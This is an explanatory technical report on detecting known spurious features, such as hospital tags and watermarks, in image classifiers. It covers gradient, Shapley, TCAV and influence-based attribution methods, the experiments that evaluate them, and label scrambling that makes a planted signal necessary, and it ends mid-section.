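# Identifying spurious input features when their form is known in advance

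## Known spurious signals and the tools for locating them

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, and it can use anything in those examples that predicts the label. Suppose the examples are X-rays, the label is cancer, and the images come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. It also sees far more cancer, so the timestamp predicts the label, and a model can score well by reading the corner and ignoring the tissue. The example comes from Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

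The timestamp is a spurious signal, meaning a part or property of the input that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to what the label stands for. This definition follows *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which adds that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. The tissue in the X-ray is the label-relevant content, which bears on the diagnosis for reasons that should hold at any hospital. A spurious signal has a known form if, before looking at any explanation of the model, an investigator can describe it well enough to recognise it, mask it or add it to a clean image. Many searches for spurious features start from such a description. According to *Salient ImageNet* (2021), most earlier discovery methods needed people to list candidates first.

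Three questions about a timestamp in an X-ray are separate, though people often conflate them: whether the timestamp is present, whether the model relies on it, and what in the image still supports a diagnosis of cancer once the timestamp is removed. A model may diagnose from tissue alone even when the timestamp is clearly visible, while another may depend on the timestamp even when the image shows a tumour that would justify the same diagnosis. In this report, reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes because the signal is present or absent. It is a property of the trained model, so nobody can determine it from the dataset alone. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that the training method substantially affected reliance even when the architecture stayed the same.

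Spurious signals also differ in how much of the input they occupy. Some appear in one location, such as a timestamp on an image. *ExSum* (2022) describes another, a hospital name that appears on most of the positive images in a COVID-19 chest X-ray dataset. In text, a single exclamation mark can be a spurious signal for positive sentiment. Other signals are spread out. Blur or a colour shift may cover the whole image, and gender in a written biography shows up in pronouns, first names and the choice of adjectives, so deleting one of these leaves the others. Most of the standard tools are suited to signals that appear in one location.

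### Scoring the features of one input

A feature attribution method scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, word or table column, contributed to one prediction. These scores, drawn over an image, form a saliency map. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class, such as cancer, and $x_i$ is one feature of the input $x$.

The simplest score is the input gradient:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

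In a gradient saliency map, a large value marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the class score a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this map with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is the pixel's importance. A linear function approximates a deep network near any given image, and that function's weights are the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all of them.

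Gradient times input multiplies this sensitivity by the feature's own value, which turns it into an estimate of what the feature contributed:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently even on a trivial model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into $x_2$. If the investor holds 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 1,000 in $x_2$, gradient times input gives $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ and $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$, so $x_1$ accounts for most of the final 115,000. Both rankings are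 correct, because the gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed, while gradient times input measures how much each input contributed to the output. In the X-ray example, a linear model with large weights on the corner pixels has a large gradient there whether or not the image has a timestamp, but gradient times input is zero wherever the corner is black.

That zero can mislead. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, a map of gradient times input can never highlight a black ball on a white background. For the same reason, it could not highlight a timestamp in black ink.

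The plain gradient has its own blind spot, which is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$:

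$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method in effect fades the image in from black and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. In the example, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives the full change of 1. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. A pixel that equals its baseline still scores zero, so the method cannot detect the black ink when the baseline is black.

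SmoothGrad deals with noise. Smilkov and colleagues observed that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, and so they averaged the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging the maps from many noisy copies of an image cancels out effects that depend on its exact pixel values and leaves the steadier ones. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" uses noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

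LIME needs no gradients at all. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, write this as

$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ lists which patches it kept, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises explanations with too many patches. The idea is that even a very crooked function is nearly straight over a short stretch. Ribeiro and colleagues name a limit that matters for signals spread over the input: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain it.

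Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output on learning that feature, over every order in which the features could be learned. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice people use approximations such as SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the difference from the average. If half the X-rays carry a timestamp and its weight is $w$,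 the timestamp feature gets $+w/2$ in a stamped image and $-w/2$ in an unstamped one. Unlike gradient times input, this score therefore counts a missing timestamp as evidence.

These methods can disagree even when they satisfy completeness. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

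Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works inside a convolutional network, at its last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid's $Z$ cells and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

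The Grad-CAM map highlights regions with patterns that favour the class. Negative values are set to zero, which discards evidence against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so it can show that a corner of the image mattered but not which marks in that corner did.

### Comparing pairs

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), methods of this kind all rely at some point on how easy linear models are to interpret. This is harmless when the model is itself linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and simple occlusion (setting one feature to zero and recording the change) then give identical scores, provided the baseline is zero. Outside that case the guarantees are weak. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods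 that satisfy completeness and also treat features separately when the model does, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. It proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of such scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a given feature. A score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and the scores may be more reliable for a particular trained network, though Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets.

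Someone who already knows what the timestamp looks like has a more direct test. They can paint it out of a stamped X-ray, or paste it into a clean one, and run the model on both. The result is a counterfactual pair: two versions of one input that differ only in whether they contain the signal. The difference

$$f(x_{\text{with}}) - f(x_{\text{without}})$$

measures reliance in that image. A claim that "the model relies on the timestamp" is usually a general one, as *ExSum* stresses, and so it needs many pairs. Adebayo and colleagues condense them into a spurious score. They take inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the signal's class, add the signal, and count the share that switches to that class. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying the model many times over reading complete and linear attributions.

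Even after pairs settle whether the model relies on the timestamp, an attribution map is still useful. Its first use is to show where else the model finds its evidence, since a pair tests only the signal that the investigator thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters, which a before-and-after test on the headers alone would have missed.

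Maps can also help people notice a signal. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. But snow is easy to see and name, and Adebayo and colleagues got much worse results with signals that users did not know about.

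Maps can also help check a single prediction. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) reports a skin-lesion classifier whose maps highlighted the dark corners of the image, and suggests that a map clearly highlighting a clinically irrelevant region could warn a doctor to disregard that prediction. However, a map that highlights the lesion does not establish that the model has learned anything medical.

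Some signals cannot be edited cleanly. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and there is no obvious way to remove the scanner's effect from an X-ray. Even when a mark can be removed, something has to fill the gap. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that the filling may introduce artifacts or produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the signal. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP also query the model on unnatural images, because LIME greys out patches and SHAP substitutes values from other inputs. The input gradient avoids this problem but describes only the effect of tiny changes.

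### Two meanings of ground truth

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two standards for checking whether a map is correct. One is the process that generated the data, meaning which features determine the label in the world. The other is the model's behaviour, meaning which features influence its output. If a model diagnoses cancer from the timestamp, a map that highlights the timestamp describes the model correctly, even though the timestamp doesn't determine whether a patient has cancer. A map of the same prediction that highlights the tumour would look right to a radiologist but would misdescribe the model. Zhou and colleagues use the established terms for this contrast, calling an explanation plausible if it agrees with human judgement and faithful if it agrees with what the model computes.

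The choice between the two standards affects how the Shapley value is calculated, which depends on $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The interventional version draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, while the observational version draws values that tend to accompany the known ones in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two versions on a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. Its observational score was not zero, because body mass index correlates with features that the model does use.

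Chen and colleagues tested their claim that each version suits a different purpose. In a loan model, altering the features with the highest interventional scores lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default much faster than altering those with the highest observational scores. In a simulated drug-response task where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the outcome, observational scores recovered more of the true genes. A timestamp that a model does not use could still receive a high observational score because timestamps and tumours occur together, so measuring the model's reliance on it requires interventional scores. Observational scores are useful in bias audits, where they can show that a sensitive attribute the developers left out still affects predictions through its correlates.

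Confusion between the standards also affects how researchers judge new methods. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no ground truth for their maps, assessed them partly by visual coherence, or whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would fail that test because the classifier relies on snow, which is part of the background. A strong correlation in the data does not show which features a model uses either. Even if every cancer X-ray carried a timestamp, an accurate model might be using the timestamp, the tumour or both. To know which features a model must be using, researchers have to build the data so that no other features would work. Where they cannot do that, they have to rely on indirect measures of quality.

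## Hospital tags on hand X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues built data of this kind for an imagined scenario in which an engineer must check a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays before a hospital deploys it. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the images, and the question is whether explanations of its predictions would reveal this to her. An earlier experiment led by Adebayo, with the backgrounds of dog and bird photographs, had given encouraging results, but the investigators in that experiment knew the signal in advance.

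The main dataset has 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which a model must sort into five stages of bone development from infancy to post-puberty. The other two datasets are knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a spurious feature, the researchers altered the training images of a single class by adding a small tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand data that class was pre-puberty, so a network could recognise a pre-puberty hand by finding the tag.

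Training on tagged images makes reliance likely without guaranteeing it, so the researchers checked each model with the spurious score, the share of clean images from other predicted classes that switch to the signal's class once the signal is added. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for a clean image $x$, let $x+s$ be the same image with the signal added, and let $j$ be the class that carried the signal in training. Then

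$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x+s) = j \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Models that scored above 0.85 for one of the signals counted as spurious. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The models were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, both tiny by 2026 standards.

### Four measures of similarity

With both kinds of model in hand, the researchers could compare explanations whose correct content they knew. Write $E_{\text{spu}}(x)$ for the spurious model's explanation of image $x$ and $E_{\text{norm}}(x)$ for the normal model's. Let $G$ be the ideal explanation of a spurious model on a tagged image, which highlights the tag and nothing else, and let $S$ be a measure of similarity. The four measures are

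$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{K-SSD} &= S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x+s),\, G\big)\\
\text{CCM} &= S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)\\
\text{FAM} &= S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x+s),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x+s)\big)\\
\text{FAM-GT} &= S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x+s),\, G\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

K-SSD, the known spurious signal detection measure, should be high, because the explanation of a model that relies on the tag should highlight the tag. CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, applies to the engineer's situation, in which none of the images she inspects contains the tag. A high CCM means that the spurious model's explanations look like a normal model's and give her no reason to worry. FAM, the false alarm measure, is high when a normal model's explanation of a tagged image resembles a spurious model's. FAM-GT compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal map of the tag, and a high value means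 that the explanation highlights the tag even though the model ignores it.

For attribution maps, $S$ is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, a standard way of comparing two images. It slides a small window over both and compares their average brightness ($\mu$), their contrast (the variance $\sigma^2$) and how closely their patterns of light and dark agree (the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$):

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

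The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, because two unrelated natural images scored below 0.005 in their tests.

### Maps of tagged and blurred images

The researchers tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each activation layer during the backward pass. The average scores for the tag were as follows.

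| Data | Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Bone age | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
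| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, a plain gradient map that highlights the tag is little evidence that the model relies on it, although the K-SSD column looks encouraging, especially for guided backpropagation. The spurious model's maps match the ideal map of the tag at 0.71, while the maps of a normal model, which ignores the tag, match it at 0.76. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the gap is probably not noise. Integrated gradients on the hand X-rays did better, with 0.67 for the spurious model and 0.46 for the normal one, but an engineer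 with a single model has no second map to compare.

Guided backpropagation has the highest K-SSD on every dataset and also the highest FAM and FAM-GT. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that maps from methods of this type barely depend on the weights in a network's upper layers. A map that hardly depends on what the network has learned will look much the same for a spurious model and a normal one.

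In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The models trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

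The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including integrated gradients, to test photographs with and without the watermark. Whichever photographs the model had trained on, pixels in the watermark area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in these scores, while training on the uneven or the half-and-half version explained 2 to 3 per cent. The maps highlighted the watermark most for models trained without watermarks, and an edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced similar pictures. The researchers took absolute values of the scores, which discards whether a pixel counted for or against "dog", so signed maps might separate the models better.

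If visual prominence drives these maps, that could also explain the low scores for blur, which removes edges and contrast. K-SSD for the blurred background was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and datasets, even though the investigators knew what to look for. The size of the failure is uncertain because the appendix to the 2022 paper also contains an older table for blur in the hand data, with similarities of 0.49 to 0.92, and does not explain the difference. In the text, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that every method performed poorly on blur.

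The CCM results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Every method except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on the tag, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two models' maps of clean images did differ. The researchers still conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer to an unknown tag. That is plausible, because a map can differ from a sound model's without looking wrong, but a similarity score cannot establish it. Two sound models trained from different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps.

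Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with a different test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each of several planted signals, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on new models. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one dataset and almost always on the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the easier dataset, it succeeded even with images that had no signal and came from classes unconnected with it, though people could see nothing wrong in those explanations. The explanations therefore contained information that distinguished spurious models from normal ones, but the classifier had learned from labelled examples of models with the same signal, which the engineer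 doesn't have.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that the similarity scores have no fixed baseline. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, compared with 1.000 for an ideal method. A score of 0.65 or 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how random heatmaps score on the same data. This is less of a problem for the comparison between 0.71 and 0.76, because both scores come from the same photographs and the same ideal map.

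For an engineer who has only clean images, a saliency map that highlights the wrong place is weak evidence of a hidden tag, because such maps are common. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline of the abnormality for 57.5 per cent of findings with one network and 38.1 per cent with another. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8 per cent of the time.

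### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, measures the effect of a concept that the user defines by example. To test the tag, the user collects images that have it and images that don't, runs them all through the network, and records the activations $h$ at one hidden layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points towards "more tag" inside the network. For an image $x$ and a class $k$, the product

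$$\nabla_h f_k(x) \cdot v$$

is positive if a small step in that direction would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which this happens, and 0.5 is what a random direction would give. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept to guard against flukes. Besides the planted signals, their concepts for the hand X-rays were the regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the finger joints and the wrist.

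They compared sets of concept scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. The test distinguished spurious models from normal ones when the concept was the tag or the stripes, but not when it was the blur. When they left out the planted signal and compared only the anatomical concepts, the test could not tell the two kinds of model apart. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but it gives an engineer nothing to act on. Unlike the maps, TCAV did not falsely implicate the normal models.

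Later work qualifies that advantage. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted the outline of a microscope lens into skin photographs and examined a network trained without any such outlines. In the test images, the lens appeared mostly with melanoma, which the network does respond to, so concept vectors gave the lens substantial importance. In a further check with a timestamp that no network had trained on, the importance from standard concept vectors ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent of the total across similar sets of images, although the correct value was zero. The researchers' own method, which estimates each concept's share of a layer's variation after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis, stayed below 1 per cent in both checks.

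The choice of example images matters in other ways too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can recognise a concept accurately while relying on features that only occur alongside it, so an accurate concept vector may still point in the wrong direction. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the TCAV score also changes with the random images used as the contrast set, even when the model and concept stay the same. For a hospital tag, the safest example images are counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the tag.

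Training-point ranking explains a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most. The version that Adebayo and colleagues tested uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss $\ell$ on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ had counted for slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the weights would settle after the change. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

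If the engineer picks a tagged X-ray, the top of a spurious model's list fills with other tagged X-rays, and she may notice the tags. The list for an untagged X-ray does not reveal that the model relies on them. A common quality check for such lists, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class, can also mislead her, because this share rose for spurious models. A tagged pre-puberty hand brings up other tagged pre-puberty hands, which are all of the correct class, so relying on the tag improves the score.

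### The 200-person study

To find out what people make of these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, though 99 of the 200 reported limited familiarity with the subject or none. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, predictions alone. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

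| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led people who had not heard about the signals to reject the spurious model, though the median rating fell from 4 with predictions alone to 3, the middle of the scale. Among people who knew about the signals, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the model, with a median of 2. Those shown SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3. TCAV may have worked better because its output names the signal and gives it a number, whereas people looking at a map have to decide whether a bright patch matters. The medians are coarse, though, and it is strange that people who knew about the signals and saw only predictions rated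 the spurious model above the normal one.

A more recent experiment suggests that recognising the evidence is only part of the difficulty. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently using the background, which had no bearing on the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about how the AI would perform on other images. Their average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a reliable difference. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred the varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the repeated one. Müller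 and Klausing note that a watermark is easier to isolate than a whole scene, so people might do better with a hospital tag.

### Using the methods on a suspected tag

The practical advice in the 2022 paper follows from these results and applies to signals that people can see. An attribution map used to check a tag should come from an image that contains the tag and be computed for the class that the tag predicts. A map of a clean hand, or a map for "late puberty" when the tag goes with pre-puberty, can miss the model's reliance on the tag entirely. TCAV should test the tag itself as a concept against the same class, and training-point ranking should start from a tagged test image.

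An engineer who can follow this advice already has a tagged image and a suspected class, so she can also compute the spurious score. This score does not depend on how conspicuous the tag looks. Given the rate of false alarms, she should compute it before looking at any map.

Some known signals, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, are invisible, so nobody can paste them into an image. For these signals, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the suspect model with two others. One does the same task but was trained on balanced data, in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated, and the other predicts sex. The method divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution in each model, and checks whether the suspect model's ranking correlates with the sex predictor's. The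 balanced model provides the comparison the engineer lacked, because regions that are merely conspicuous should rank highly for it too. The evidence is still correlational, and the method needs sex labels for the training data.

Automatic searches are meant for people who don't already suspect a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues tried a variant of TCAV that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective on stripes and blur. Spectral relevance analysis groups large numbers of attribution maps to find images that a model handles in the same unusual way. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that it worked poorly on complex features and on data in which very few images broke the spurious pattern.

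### A red patch on sheep

Sometimes a network misclassifies an image because a spurious feature is missing from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. On one such image, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. Grad-CAM can only highlight what is in the image, so it could not show that the missing square caused the error.

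Their remedy, training feature attribution, combines training-point ranking with a saliency map. It first scores how similarly a test example and a training example would push the network's weights:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where each $z$ is an image together with its label. If $S$ is close to 1, a training step on one example also reduces the loss on the other. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of the parts of that image responsible for its influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps of those images highlighted the square.

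Bacha and George also checked that such maps pick out pixels that matter for learning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they kept only the top 20 per cent of pixels in an influential training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20 per cent instead, it rose by 0.083.

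In another experiment, they added a red square to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set, then pasted it onto test photographs of ships. As the share grew, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and the maps of the most harmful training images concentrated more on the square. Part of the trend in the maps may be automatic, because the square will appear in more of the mapped images when more dogs have it. The square is also conspicuous, and the watermark results of Clark and colleagues give reason to suspect that a gradient map would highlight it anyway. To separate the square's influence from its visibility, one could train a network with the square on both sheep and cows and map its training images in the same way.

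## Watermarks on bird photographs with scrambled labels

Adding a red square or a hospital tag to one class of training images gives a network an easy signal to learn, but the network may also use the rest of the image. If researchers assume that a correct map highlights only the added signal, they can mark an accurate map as wrong.

An early experiment with a known signal had this problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed birds on photographs of sky and dogs on photographs of bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network also classified empty pictures of sky and bamboo correctly 97 per cent of the time, so it could classify by background alone. The researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and none of the animal. Maps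 from 13 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with this ideal map. The other two methods, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

Scores were higher on a second standard, ranging from 0.78 to 0.98. The researchers ran each attribution method on the bare background and used the result to weight the ideal map, so the standard depends on the method being tested. It measures whether the map of the background stays the same when an animal is in front of it, and a method that consistently highlighted the wrong part of the background would still score well. One SmoothGrad variant scored 0.075 on the first standard and 0.98 on the second.

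In the same work, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Those who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave a normal model a median rating of 4 out of 5 and a model that relied on backgrounds a median of 2. Those who saw integrated gradients maps gave both models a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some recommended selling it.

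Zhou and colleagues objected to the assumption behind the ideal map. A model trained on the birds and dogs also classifies well from the animals alone, so a map that highlights the dog could be correct. The K-SSD score for hospital tags has the same weakness, because a network that changes its answer when a tag appears may still use the bones when there isn't one.

A network can also ignore one of two signals completely. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. When tested on the objects separately, it was right every time on the edge objects but only half the time on the central ones, which is no better than guessing. Two images are too few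 to show how often this happens in practice.

### Making the edit necessary

Zhou and colleagues weaken the link between the original image and the label, so that no model can score well without the planted signal. Suppose the photographs show two species of bird, gulls and terns. For each photograph, the researcher keeps the original label with probability $r$ and otherwise swaps it for the other one, regardless of what the picture shows. The researcher then edits the photograph according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled "gull", whichever bird it shows. The network trains on the edited photographs with the new labels, and the test photographs go through the same procedure.

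A model that ignores the watermark can learn at most which species the photograph shows. If it always answers with that species, it is right with probability $r$. If it always answers with the other species, it is right with probability $1-r$. No other rule based on the bird does better, so

$$\text{accuracy without the edit} \le \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

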